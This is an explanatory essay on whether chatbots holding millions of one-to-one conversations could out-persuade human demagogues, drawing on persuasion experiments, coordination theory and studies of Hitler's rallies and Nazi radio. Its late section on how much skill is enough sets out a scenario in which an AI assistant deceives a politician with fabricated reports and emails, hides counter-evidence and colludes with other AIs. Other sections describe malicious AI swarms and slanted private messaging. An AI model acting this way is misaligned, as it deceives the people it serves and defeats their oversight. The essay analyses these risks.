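# The reach of human demagogues and one-to-one AI persuasion at scale

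## What limits a demagogue's personal reach, and what AI might change

A demagogue is a political leader who seeks power by appealing to popular grievances and prejudices. According to Merriam-Webster's *Word of the Day* (2021), the ancient Greeks first used the word as praise for a leader whose oratory served the common people. Oratory is still the demagogue's main tool. A speech in a hall reaches several thousand people, and radio and television raise the audience to millions, but everyone hears the same words. A chatbot that runs on a large language model (software that learns to write from huge amounts of text) can hold a different conversation with each person in the hall at the same time.

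Some writers think one-to-one persuasion at scale could give AI far more influence than any demagogue has had. Beth Barnes, in the online essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, calls existing persuasion "very bottlenecked on personalized interaction time". Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, warn that directly persuading millions of people at once could quickly shift mass opinion. Others doubt AI would have this much influence, because most people never enter a persuasive conversation with an AI, and those who do may not change their views much or for long.

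### The arithmetic of personal contact

A broadcast, such as a rally speech or a radio address, sends one message to many people. It takes the speaker about the same effort whether a thousand people listen or ten million. But individual contact is limited by personal bandwidth, the number of people one persuader can deal with individually in a given time.

The median persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes in the experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). A leader who held such conversations for 16 hours a day, without a break, would get through 68 a day and about 25,000 a year. At that rate, speaking once to each of 10 million people would take about 400 years. Cutting the conversations to three minutes would reduce that to about 86 years, still far too long for an election campaign.

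A leader can get round this limit by recruiting followers. About 4,900 of them on the same punishing schedule could cover the 10 million in a month, as could about 9,800 working eight-hour days. Political movements have long divided the work this way. Even Adolf Hitler, who spoke at hundreds of rallies, left most personal contact to local party workers. The limit therefore applies much less to a leader's organisation than to the leader in person. But the organisation has to find volunteers, train them and keep them on message, and voters still meet a follower rather than the leader.

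An AI service can run as many conversations as its operator has computing power for, and computing is cheap. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, put it at around $0.05 a conversation. At that price 10 million conversations cost $500,000. (Their chatbot typed fewer than 300 words in a typical exchange in the team's survey experiments, so longer conversations with the same model would cost more.)

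When Chen and colleagues recruited people to chat with a bot, most of the cost came from getting them to talk. The team bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting users to chat, and one version offered a dollar for doing so. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid offer, 102 typed at least one statement to the chatbot and 73, or under 1 percent, typed at least two. If that rate held, 10 million two-statement conversations would need an audience of about 1.1 billion. Each one-statement conversation cost $2.64, including advertising and gift cards, and computing made up about 2 percent of that.

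A political campaign might do even worse, since people tend to respond more readily to a university than to other sponsors. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and a company that runs one of these chatbots doesn't need to buy an advertisement to start the conversation. Everyone else has to get through the platforms' login and verification systems first, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect those systems to tighten as AI becomes more powerful.

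In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to imagine outreach from a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. On a scale from 1 to 7, average willingness to take part was 3.58 in the US and 3.80 in the UK, a little below the midpoint, with no detectable difference between a human campaigner and an AI chatbot. Respondents did rate the AI version as less acceptable, by a bit over half a point, and thought worse of the organisation behind it. However, responses to an imagined invitation are weak evidence of how people would respond to a real one, and the Meta figures suggest that almost nobody may take part even when survey answers are near the midpoint.

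### Four possible advantages

The contrast between the hall and the chatbot runs together several differences. Any of them could be real without the others.

One limit is the number of people reached. In the 2025 essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Ben Tappin argues that this number varies far more than the persuasiveness of messages. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. Exposure here means whether, how often and for how long people encounter a message. On this measure alone, AI has no obvious edge over a demagogue with a national radio network. But AI could reach a radio-sized audience through individual conversations, which would be new.

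Tailoring means changing a message to suit what the persuader knows about the individual who receives it. Campaigns already do a version of this called microtargeting, choosing among messages using data such as the recipient's age, party or personality. In an example from the University of Oxford (2024), a 28-year-old liberal woman with a degree and no religion might get a very different message than a religious, conservative man of 61 who left education after high school. Campaigns can do this by letter, without a conversation.

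Interactivity means responding to what the person says during the conversation, with or without prior data on them. A canvasser who knows nothing about a householder can still answer the objection the householder has just raised. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tried to isolate the value of conversation by comparing AI conversations with a 200-word persuasive message that an AI had written in advance. The conversations moved opinion further than the message did, by 2.9 percentage points (41 percent) with one model and 3.6 points (52 percent) with another. But they lasted nine minutes on average, far longer than it takes to read 200 words, so some of the gain may come from the extra time and material rather than from the interactivity.

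Throughput, the amount of text or information a persuader delivers per minute within one conversation, is easily confused with personal bandwidth. A very fast human typist has high throughput but can still talk to only one person at a time.

AI might also persuade through a lasting relationship, in which a person talks to the system for weeks or months and comes to treat it as a companion or trusted adviser. Burtell and Woodside imagine a virtual romantic partner that asks its user about last night's political debate and then steers the conversation towards doubts about one of the candidates. A single chat between strangers can't test the effect of such a relationship. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, all the persuaders, human and AI, were strangers to the people they talked to, and the team caution that AI's lead may not hold against persuaders whom an audience already knows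 and trusts.

Each of these advantages therefore needs separate evidence. If a chatbot with no data on its users is more persuasive than a leaflet, we can't conclude anything about tailoring from that result. A service with 100 million users has reach but may not have changed anyone's vote.

### How researchers measure persuasion

Most experiments on AI persuasion randomly assign people either to a persuasive conversation or to a control group that does something similar without the persuasion. In the main studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation, and rated it again. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for their initial ratings. People's opinions can change on their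 own, and answering the same question twice can also shift their answers. Comparing the groups removes these effects because they occur in the control group too.

Researchers usually report the result in percentage points, whose meaning depends on the outcome measured. On a 0-to-100 agreement scale, a 12-point effect means that the average answer moved by 12 points. Nearly everyone may have moved a little, or a few people may have moved a lot, so the effect doesn't mean that 12 percent of people changed sides. When the outcome is a yes-or-no action, such as signing a petition, a 12-point effect does mean that 12 more people in every hundred took that action.

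Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants five to ten months later, and 2,782 of them rated the proposals again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9, so about a seventh of it had persisted. Whether further conversations would renew the effect is an open question, and for a politician a year away from an election, the answer may matter more than the size of the initial effect.

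Averages like these are hard to compare across methods that reach different shares of the public. Economists who study advertising and campaigns often use the persuasion rate instead: the share of people exposed to a message who change their behaviour, among those who would not otherwise have acted that way. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, calculate it as

$$f = 100 \times \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{1}{1 - y_0}$$

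Here $y_T$ and $y_C$ are the shares of the treatment and control groups who take the action, $e_T$ and $e_C$ are the shares who receive the message, and $y_0$ is the share who would act without any message. When $y_0$ can't be observed, $y_C$ replaces it.

A small rise in turnout can reflect a high rate of persuasion. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give an example in which a campaign mails reminders to vote and turnout rises by 1 percentage point. Suppose only 10 percent of the treatment group received the reminder, and 80 percent would have voted anyway. In a group of 1,000, 100 people received the reminder, and 20 of them were not already going to vote. A rise of 1 percentage point is 10 extra voters, so the reminder persuaded 10 of those 20 people, a persuasion rate of 50 percent.

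Real persuasion rates tend to be lower. In a 1920s experiment by the political scientist Harold Gosnell, a card reminding people to register as voters raised registration from 33 to 42 percent. If everyone read the card, it persuaded 9 of every 67 people who would not otherwise have registered, a rate of 13.4 percent. In New Haven in 1998, door-to-door canvassing raised turnout by 2.4 points, but the canvassers reached just 27 percent of the households on their list. Among the people they reached, the persuasion rate was roughly 16 percent. For mailed cards with the same content, it was 1 percent.

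The measure is sensitive to its inputs. If 20 percent of voters in the reminder example had received the mailing, the rate would drop from 50 percent to 25. A deeper difficulty is that nobody can observe the same person both with and without the message. Sung Jae Jun and Sokbae Lee, in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, show that the usual formula generally fails to recover the true rate and often overstates it.

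A high persuasion rate also doesn't guarantee a large total. Suppose a broadcast wins over 1 percent of 10 million persuadable listeners, and a chatbot wins over 10 percent of the 500,000 persuadable people who agree to talk to it. The broadcast persuades 100,000 people and the chatbot 50,000.

### Changed answers and changed votes

Most AI persuasion studies record people's survey answers a few minutes after the conversation. Voting happens later, after the other side has made its case, and requires people to turn out.

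Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey experiment would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent, with a median of 14 percent. The team assumed that only 1 percent of the video's effect would remain but all of the chatbot's, which made the chatbot cheaper, at $48 to $74 per persuaded voter against $100 for the video. With the median answer, the video costs about $7 per persuaded voter. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who gives a different survey answer about a policy some weeks later, and the calculations don't measure actual votes.

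Some newer work does measure actions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade people to sign real petitions, which required entering a name and email address on a separate website. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. So AI can change people's behaviour as well as their opinions, at least when the action is free and takes a minute.

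The same experiments give a reason to distrust survey answers as a guide to behaviour. Across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between how much a combination shifted opinion and how many signatures it produced. Prompting the AI to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting a signature. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A demagogue needs both converts and supporters who act, and a system that is good at producing one may be mediocre at producing the other.

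Signing a petition is still quite different from voting. Turnout records in the United States are public, so researchers can check whether a particular person voted after a canvasser called. Because the choice of candidate is secret, researchers studying it have to rely on what people report or compare election results between places that did and didn't get the message.

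## Theoretical arguments about one-to-one persuasion by AI

The studies described so far mostly test one short conversation between strangers. People who expect AI to have far more influence than any demagogue usually have longer contact in mind.

### Barnes's argument from personal time

Beth Barnes made this case in 2021 in *Risks from AI persuasion*, drawing heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman. She began by accepting that brief, impersonal persuasion doesn't achieve much. She thought American canvassers had a small effect, if any. Studies of propaganda had found shifts of around 1 or 2 percentage points in vote share, though often from only a few minutes of television a week. Only about 5 percent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017.

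Barnes thinks friends and partners probably have much more influence, because they can spend hours with one person and have usually earned some trust, although she concedes that good data are hard to find. An AI system isn't short of time, so even with ordinary human skill it could have a very large effect on opinion, as long as people choose to spend many hours with it.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from friends to chatbots. Couples often agree about politics partly because people choose partners who already share their views. Spouses may also adopt each other's opinions because they share finances and want to avoid arguments at home, pressures that a chatbot can't exert. An AI companion may therefore have less influence than the agreement between couples suggests.

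Long contact could also make up for the fading effects of a single conversation. Barnes points out that a persuader doesn't have to win someone over permanently in one conversation if the person comes to trust this source above others and returns to it before the effect wears off.

Barnes described three systems to make the idea precise enough to forecast. She defined one level of ability, which she called highly competent persuasion, through a hypothetical conversation. Someone is told that they are about to talk to an AI that has a simulated face, can fake videos and may be lying, and they then talk to it for as long as they like. The system qualifies if there is about a 50 percent chance that they come away trusting it more than their other sources of information, and keep trusting it more for the next few days unless another system talks them out of it.

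A companion bot is an AI persona tailored to one person, who can use it as much as they want. After some months, there is about a 50 percent chance that the person has formed an emotional bond with it and wants to keep talking. It sways their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic, opinionated partner would, and whoever runs it has full control over which opinions it conveys. Users trust an assistant bot because it is useful and reliably right about everyday matters they can check. As a result, there is again about a 50 percent chance that a user turns to it on matters they can't check, expects it to know more than their friends do, and lets it filter their news.

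In 2021, Barnes gave highly competent persuasion a 15 percent chance of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI that can carry out long-term strategic plans, and gave each of the two bots a 30 percent chance. After that point, she thought, persuasion would be just one of many tools that an AI could use to gain power. The forecasts assume about $100 million of dedicated effort on top of general progress in machine learning. They don't cover how many people would fall for such a system or whether anyone would build it, and Barnes called them "very made-up numbers".

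Barnes thought AI might become persuasive early because persuasion is easy to practise. Developers can ask people straight after a chat whether they have changed their minds, and at $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations. But she also noted that what people say just after a chat is a poor guide to lasting belief or later action, and the petition experiments support this.

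### How a relationship might help

Burtell and Woodside describe how an AI could use a long relationship to persuade someone. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise may not see them again for months, whereas an AI can check in as often as works best and adjust its approach based on results with other patients. People may also be less skeptical of an AI they trust. Shoppers doubt an advertiser who calls something the best product ever, but they might believe the same claim from a personal assistant.

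The same paper also gives reasons to expect AI to be less persuasive. An AI has no body language. It also has no first-hand experience, so its restaurant review is worth less than a diner's. Many people distrust new technology or the company behind it. People also tend to adopt the views of those around them, but in 2023 it was unclear whether they would do this in a private chat with an AI.

Early figures on companion chatbots mostly measured use. In an in-house study, the Chinese companion chatbot Xiaoice averaged 23 conversational turns per session, compared with nine for text messaging between people. So people will spend time talking to a chatbot, which Barnes's argument depends on, but this isn't evidence that they will adopt its politics.

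### How much skill is enough

An AI could win over more people than a single demagogue even if it were less persuasive in each conversation, because it can talk to far more people. Suppose a demagogue has 25,000 private conversations a year and wins over 10 percent of the people he talks to, or 2,500. An AI half as persuasive that talked to 10 million people would win over 500,000. This goes further than a common reply to doubts about superhuman persuasion, which is that AI needs to be only slightly better than people because it can use a small edge so many times.

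Skill matters more when AI is compared with the demagogue's organisation. If his followers talk to the same 10 million people and also convert 10 percent, they win over a million. An AI that converts 11 percent wins over 1.1 million. The extra 100,000 could decide a close election, but that is hardly a new kind of power. AI already has some such edge, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that it out-persuades even expert humans. Most of its advantage over a large party would still come from not having to recruit and manage thousands of volunteers.

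A small edge grows when several people all have to agree. If a plan needs the consent of five officials and a human adviser has an even chance with each, the chance of getting all five is about 3 percent. With a 60 percent chance for each, it rises to about 8 percent. (This assumes that the officials decide independently. In practice they talk to one another, which could help or hurt.)

A persuader hardly needs scale if its targets are powerful enough. The 2026 essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a busy politician whose AI assistant falsely claims that a longtime adviser is disloyal. The politician once ignored the assistant's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state later spent $40 million on emergency repairs. A think-tank report and many emails from constituents seem to support the claim about the adviser, but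 AI fabricated the report and some of the emails. When the politician asks for evidence against the claim, the assistant offers the weakest it can find.

A politician has good reason to trust an AI assistant that is usually right, and rivals who stop to check everything will fall behind, so the assistant's influence depends little on eloquence. The essay claims that such an AI could get most people to do something slightly outside normal opinion, but couldn't convince them that 1 + 1 = 3.

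Human courtiers have always had this sort of influence over rulers, but one AI model could advise a whole government at once, including the colleagues whom a politician would normally ask for a second opinion. The scenario assumes a lot, namely that the AI is trying to deceive its users, that different AIs collude, and that nobody has taken precautions. The essay suggests some precautions, such as denying the AI a large memory shared across government and enabling competing AIs to catch each other's lies.

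### Resistance, attention and rivals

Barnes gives an evolutionary argument against easy manipulation. Our ancestors gained by manipulating others and lost when others manipulated them, so natural selection should have left few simple tricks that work on everyone. Natural selection did little to make humans good at mathematics, which left machines plenty of room to overtake them, but people have been practising persuasion and defence against it for as long as they have had language. Deliberate searches for such tricks have also gone badly. MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War research into mind control, had little success, though Barnes's impression is that the agency ran it carelessly.

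Some sceptics also doubt that AI could be much more persuasive than the best humans. The stronger player reliably wins at chess, but success in sales may depend more on finding the right customers and making many attempts than on talent. If political persuasion works like sales, a very intelligent AI might be only a little better than a good canvasser in any one conversation. But AI can make a very large number of attempts, so a low ceiling on skill wouldn't rule out a large total effect.

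People can also learn to resist AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested short warnings. The general warning was that language models can sound confident while being inaccurate or one-sided, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. A more specific warning also named the side the AI had been instructed to argue for. If a few sentences help, the public may become harder to persuade as it gets used to chatbots.

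The strength of the resistance argument depends on trust. It is a strong objection to highly competent persuasion, where the person knows that the AI may be lying, but a much weaker one when the persuader is an assistant that has been right a thousand times. Such an assistant could be accurate about train times and slanted about politics, much as a newspaper can have a reliable sports section and a partisan front page. Newspaper readers can all see the same front page and learn to allow for its politics, but each user of a slanted assistant sees only their own conversation, and the assistant's owner has no reason to warn them.

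Listeners have limited attention, even if an AI persuader has unlimited time. Talking to 10 million people for fourteen minutes each takes up 2.3 million hours of their time, however cheap the AI is to run. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, point to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake Twitter accounts in 2016. Just 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues interpret this as showing the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. But if the campaign failed because most people rarely saw the posts, writing more of them wouldn't fix that.

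A flood of AI content could even help human demagogues. When feeds fill with AI-written posts, Schroeder and colleagues expect users and ranking algorithms to fall back on signs of trust such as fame, follower counts and verification badges. Attention would then shift towards celebrities and politicians who already have an audience.

Rival persuaders will also have AI, and if two parties use equally good systems on the same voters, much of the effect should cancel out. AI would then increase the amount of persuasion without giving either side control. But this requires the same people to hear both sides, and a person may have only one AI companion or trusted assistant. Barnes worried that people would use AI to keep themselves and their children inside a single ideology. Each side's national support might then stay level while the two sides' views moved further apart.

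Schroeder and colleagues also doubt that well-meaning AI would cancel out malicious AI. They argue that outrage spreads more easily online than nuance, and that honest campaigners won't impersonate people. The argument is stronger for public posts than for private conversations, where a message doesn't have to spread.

### What a rally adds

The argument so far has treated opinion as something each person changes alone, but a demagogue usually wants people to act together, which is harder. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe studies coordination problems, in which each person wants to take part only if others do.

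Suppose 1,000 people in a town want the mayor gone, and each will march only if at least 500 others do. A chatbot could win over every one of them in private and they might all still stay at home, because none of them knows about the other 999. A rally solves this problem by creating common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. The further levels matter because if I know that you oppose the mayor but think you don't know that I do, I'll expect you to stay at home, and so I'll stay at home too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* notes that an announcement can have an effect even when it contains nothing new, because it turns what everyone already knew into common knowledge.

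Chwe describes a 1996 telephone campaign that closely resembles a low-tech chatbot campaign. Callers working for Bob Dole, then running for the Republican presidential nomination, made more than 10,000 calls to Iowa voters attacking a rival's tax plan. A Dole spokesperson defended the calls by saying that they matched the campaign's television commercials. But a television viewer knows that many others are watching the same commercial, while the people who got a call had little idea whether anyone else had.

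Governments seem to understand the difference between public and private messages. Chwe notes that censors target mass meetings, publications, flags and even graffiti, all of which show people that others have seen the message too. When Egypt's president Anwar el-Sadat tried to raise the price of bread in 1977, major riots broke out. Afterwards the government gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly mixed in cheaper corn flour. Each family could notice the change in its own loaf but couldn't tell how many others had noticed. A leader in power might like one-to-one AI because it could answer each person's complaint without revealing how many others share it.

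Field experiments give the argument some support. In *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, Arias (2019) tested an audio soap opera against domestic violence in a rural community in Mexico. Some people listened privately at home, while others heard it over the village loudspeaker or in community meetings. Arias found no evidence that private listening changed attitudes. Public listening increased rejection of violence, though it also made people more pessimistic about whether violence would decline. In Rwanda, Elizabeth Levy Paluck ran a year-long experiment with a radio soap opera about reducing prejudice and conflict. The program changed listeners' behavior and their sense of what others considered normal, but had little effect on their personal beliefs.

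Neither programme could answer a listener's objections, so these results don't show that a private conversation would fail. Chatbots clearly change private opinions. The experiments suggest that public messages can also change behaviour in a way that private ones don't. Researchers have tried to separate these two effects in studies of Nazi radio.

Coordination matters less for a secret vote, because people can back a candidate alone and without risk. It matters most for street protests, intimidation and seizures of power, where taking part is dangerous unless the crowd is large. AI persuasion could therefore be effective in elections but weak at building a movement.

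### Could an AI organise the people it talks to?

An AI that talks to a million people could record how many of them agree, which none of them knows. It could tell each supporter that 40,000 others have promised to march on Saturday, introduce neighbours to each other, or set up a group chat. This is a small technical step. Chwe compares it to switching an email from blind carbon copy to carbon copy, so that recipients can see who else got the message.

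An AI could also collect conditional promises. For example, people could sign up for a protest, and the AI would call on them to turn out only once enough had signed up. Chwe describes a similar mechanism in *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge* (2015). Callisto, a website that a nonprofit was then developing, would let survivors of sexual assault upload evidence and would forward it to the authorities only if someone else reported the same attacker. No survivor would have to be the sole accuser or find the others first.

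People may not need full common knowledge to coordinate. In *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015), an organiser tells two people that she is willing to act and learns that they are too, then relies on the link between them to pass on the rest. An AI could create such links. According to Chwe, networks in which people's friends also know each other tend to be better for coordination, even though news travels through them more slowly. So an AI would probably do better to bring together people on the same street or in the same workplace than to pair up scattered sympathisers.

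The difficulty is credibility, because someone whose chatbot reports 40,000 promises can't see the other people, as someone standing in a crowd of that size can. That person has to trust the report and also believe that the other 39,999 trust it.

AI could also be used to imitate a crowd. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) uses a similar definition to distinguish swarms from ordinary botnets and from fake personas that humans still largely direct. By posing as many independent people, a swarm could make a fringe view look like majority opinion. Its agents could also work at the edges of social networks, where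 early mobilisation often begins. Schroeder and colleagues describe these harms as possible under certain conditions, and nobody has yet shown that a swarm can bring a crowd onto the streets.

In a coordination problem, where people act only if they expect others to, a false report of support can become true. If enough people believe a false report that 40,000 will march, 40,000 may turn up, and they can then see for themselves that the support is real. This is the best reason to think that AI could do the demagogue's organising as well as his persuading. But if only 200 people turn up, they all learn that the support was fake, and the next call will be harder to believe. Online support also becomes weaker evidence as people come to assume that many accounts are artificial, so a physical crowd, or a leader known to draw one, becomes more valuable.

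### When listeners compare notes

A demagogue who promises farmers higher food prices and townspeople lower ones at the same rally will get caught, but a chatbot could make each promise in private. Whether this would work depends on how much people talk to each other. Economists have studied this question using models of "Bayesian persuasion", in which a sender chooses what information to reveal and rational receivers, who know the sender's strategy, update their beliefs.

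Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi (2025), in *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication*, give an example with nine customers and a company that needs five of them to adopt its software. Everyone starts out thinking that there is a 1 in 3 chance that the software is good, and will adopt it if that chance reaches 1 in 2. If the software is good, the company privately recommends it to all nine. If it's bad, then nine times out of ten the company recommends it to five customers picked at random, and otherwise to nobody. For a customer who gets a recommendation, the chance that the software is good is

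$$\frac{\frac{1}{3}}{\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{9}{10} \times \frac{5}{9}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

which is just enough. The company always succeeds with good software and succeeds nine times out of ten with bad software, so its overall chance is 14/15. If it had to send everyone the same message, it could recommend bad software only half the time before people stopped believing it, and its chance would fall to 2/3. Private messages work better because the company has to mislead only five people out of nine.

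The advantage changes when customers share what they heard:

| Who compares notes | Company's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 14/15 (93%) |
| Four separate pairs | 8/9 (89%) |
| Everyone, with two neighbours in a circle | 14/15 (93%) |
| Everyone, with everyone else | 2/3 (67%) |

The company does as well when people share in a circle as when nobody shares, even though the circle involves more sharing than the pairs. In the model, the company knows who talks to whom and can design its messages around those links. The private campaign becomes equivalent to a broadcast only when everyone shares with everyone.

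A real campaign rarely has a complete map of who talks to whom, although a social media company might come close. One screenshot can also reach everybody, which makes real life more like the bottom row. But real people don't calculate like the customers in the model, and many never discuss politics.

Private messages may also be easier to plan, as the full title of *Persuading Voters: It's Easy to Whisper, It's Hard to Speak Loud* (2019) suggests. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) explains that a computer can quickly work out a private messaging scheme for winning a vote, while even approximating the best public message is computationally intractable in general. This difference probably matters little in practice, because a demagogue's speech can work without being mathematically optimal.

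A careful operator would avoid outright contradictions. It could tell farmers about the farm subsidy and commuters about the new railway, and both groups could compare notes without finding a lie. It could also have the leader give a vague speech in public and have the chatbot tell each listener privately that the speech meant what they hoped. People would discover this only if they asked each other what they thought the leader had promised.

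### What the arguments predict

If Barnes is right, the time people spend with an AI and their trust in it should affect their opinions more than the quality of its arguments. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people assistants with different political slants and following them for a year. The groups' opinions should diverge, especially among heavy users, and the gap should last as long as people keep using the assistant. If the evolutionary argument is right, the gap should stay small on anything that affects people's own lives, and shrink once they learn who controls the slant. Studies of AI companions have begun to measure parts of this.

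The attention argument implies that ten times as many campaign chatbots would add little to the time voters spend in political conversation. If rival campaigns' chatbots cancel each other out, voters who talk to both sides' AI should end up close to their original views, and voters who talk to only one side's should shift more.

To test the coordination argument, researchers could have an AI talk privately to 1,000 people about joining a protest. They could then put a random half of them in touch with one another and show that half proof of how many plan to go. If the argument is right, support for the cause should be about the same in both halves, but more of the connected half should turn up, and the gap should be wider for a risky protest than for a secret vote. If as many of the connected half turn up as would answer a leader's public call, rallies give a demagogue much less of an advantage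 over AI than Chwe's argument suggests.

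## Historical studies of rallies, marches and radio speeches

Nobody has yet run that protest experiment, but researchers have used old election returns to estimate how much rallies, marches and radio speeches helped the demagogues of the 1930s. We can't learn about tailoring or interactivity from these cases, but they provide a benchmark for AI by showing how many votes a demagogue could shift with one message and a very large audience.

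### Hitler's rallies

Adolf Hitler's speeches should have won votes if any demagogue's did. His campaign was far larger than his rivals', many contemporaries thought him an exceptional speaker, and the Nazi Party went from under 3 percent of the vote in May 1928 to over 37 percent in July 1932. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, counted 455 public appearances by Hitler between March 1927 and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. That is about 30 times as many people as he could have talked to one by one in that time.

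The attendance figure is rough. Selb and Munzert used police reports where they could, because Nazi newspapers exaggerated the crowds. They found no figure for 93 of the speeches, but someone who went to three rallies counts three times. The counties in the study had around 41 million eligible voters, so roughly nine in ten never heard Hitler in person.

Hitler's staff favoured venues in populous areas and, once he began to travel by plane in 1932, near airfields, so simply comparing the places he visited with those he didn't would be misleading. Selb and Munzert therefore estimated each county's chance of a visit from its size, its previous Nazi vote, the closeness of the last election, local party membership, the distance to an airfield, Hitler's earlier visits, and speeches by Joseph Goebbels, the party's second most important speaker. They then paired visited counties with unvisited ones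 that had had almost the same chance of a visit.

Within these pairs, they compared how much the Nazi vote changed from one election to the next, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the vote rose from 20 to 33 percent in a visited county and from 17 to 30 percent in its match. The Nazi share is higher in the visited county, but it rose by 13 points in both, so the estimated effect of the visit is zero.

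Selb and Munzert estimated these effects as a share of eligible voters. The last column, calculated from their standard errors, gives the range in which the true effect probably lies.

| Election | Effect of a visit on the Nazi vote (points) | Probable range |
|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | +0.4 | −2.0 to +2.8 |
| April 1932 (presidential runoff) | +1.2 | +0.2 to +2.2 |
| July 1932 | −2.3 | −4.1 to −0.5 |
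| November 1932 | +0.2 | −0.6 to +1.0 |
| March 1933 | +0.5 | −0.9 to +1.9 |

The runoff is the only election in which the visits clearly helped. President Paul von Hindenburg had cut the campaign to six days by emergency decree and did not campaign himself. Hitler chartered a plane and made 21 appearances, up to five a day. The short, one-sided campaign left little time for the effect to fade or for opponents to respond. But the estimate rests on only 26 pairs of counties, and the gain was far too small to change the result. If every county in Germany had gained 1.2 points, Hitler would have had about 500,000 more votes. According to Facing History's *1932 Election Results* (2022), he lost by nearly 6 million, with 36.8 percent to Hindenburg's 53.0.

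The negative result for July 1932 is odd, since the party made its biggest gains at that election. The visits may have put people off, or the matching may have failed to remove some difference between the counties. When Selb and Munzert counted only speeches from the last twelve weeks of the campaign, the estimate shrank to −0.8 and was no longer distinguishable from zero, which makes a real backlash less likely.

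The range for 1930 is wide enough to include a useful gain of 2 or 3 points. Election results for individual communities also survive from that year, and the estimate for those within five kilometres of a speech was +2.4 points, though this could be chance. So a speech may have had a local effect that disappeared over a wider area. Selb and Munzert found no sign that repeat visits or bigger crowds worked better. Earlier researchers studying Hitler's visits in Bavaria and the small state of Lippe found no effect either.

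In 1930, turnout in the counties Hitler visited fell by 2.4 points relative to matched counties, apparently because fewer people voted Communist. Selb and Munzert suspect that Nazi violence around the rallies frightened opponents into staying home. A rally can therefore influence an election without changing anyone's mind, which a chatbot has no obvious way to do.

### Effects that spread beyond the hall

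A comparison between places can detect an effect only if it differs between them. Suppose a speech wins over 3 percent of voters in the town that hears it, and newspaper reports of the speech win over 2 percent everywhere else. The comparison would show an effect of 1 percentage point, although the speech had won over at least 2 percent of voters across the whole country.

Selb and Munzert tried to guard against this by leaving a ten-kilometre buffer around the visited areas and choosing comparison areas from outside it. The buffer accounts for people who travelled to a rally from the next town, but not for people who read about it in a national newspaper. They argue that newspapers and radio couldn't have carried the speeches far, because most papers were regional, the Nazis' own national paper had few readers, and state-controlled radio was hostile. The argument is plausible for 1928 but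 less so for 1932, when Hitler was the runner-up for president and even his flights from city to city may have been news.

The estimates also measure only what a visit added to the party's other campaigning in the same place. Opponents also responded to visits. In Bavaria, both sides put out more leaflets before Hitler arrived, and rivals painted over Nazi posters. If a speech won votes and the opponents' response won them back, the net effect would be zero even though the speech had persuaded people in the hall. The net effect is still the right measure for a politician planning a tour.

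### Radio before and after Hitler took control

Radio offers a cleaner test, because in Germany the political message changed abruptly while the transmitters stayed where they were. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) describes three phases. The stations avoided politics until 1929, then favoured the government and gave the Nazis almost no airtime. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, they broadcast Nazi propaganda.

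The team estimated radio signal strength in each district from the power and location of the transmitters and the terrain in between. They compared election results in districts with better and worse reception, allowing for differences in population, occupations, unemployment, religion and earlier voting.

In September 1930, the Nazis won about 18.2 percent of the vote. Adena and colleagues estimate that the party would have won 22.3 percent without radio, so the government's broadcasts reduced its share by 4.1 points. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi control, the party won 43.9 percent, and the team estimate that it would have won 41.0 percent without radio. That 2.9-point gain is about a quarter of the party's improvement since November 1932.

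The reversal is good evidence that the broadcasts themselves affected the vote. Cities had better reception than the countryside and also voted differently, but this difference should have pushed the results in the same direction both times. In 1928, when radio was still apolitical, reception had no detectable connection with the Nazi vote.

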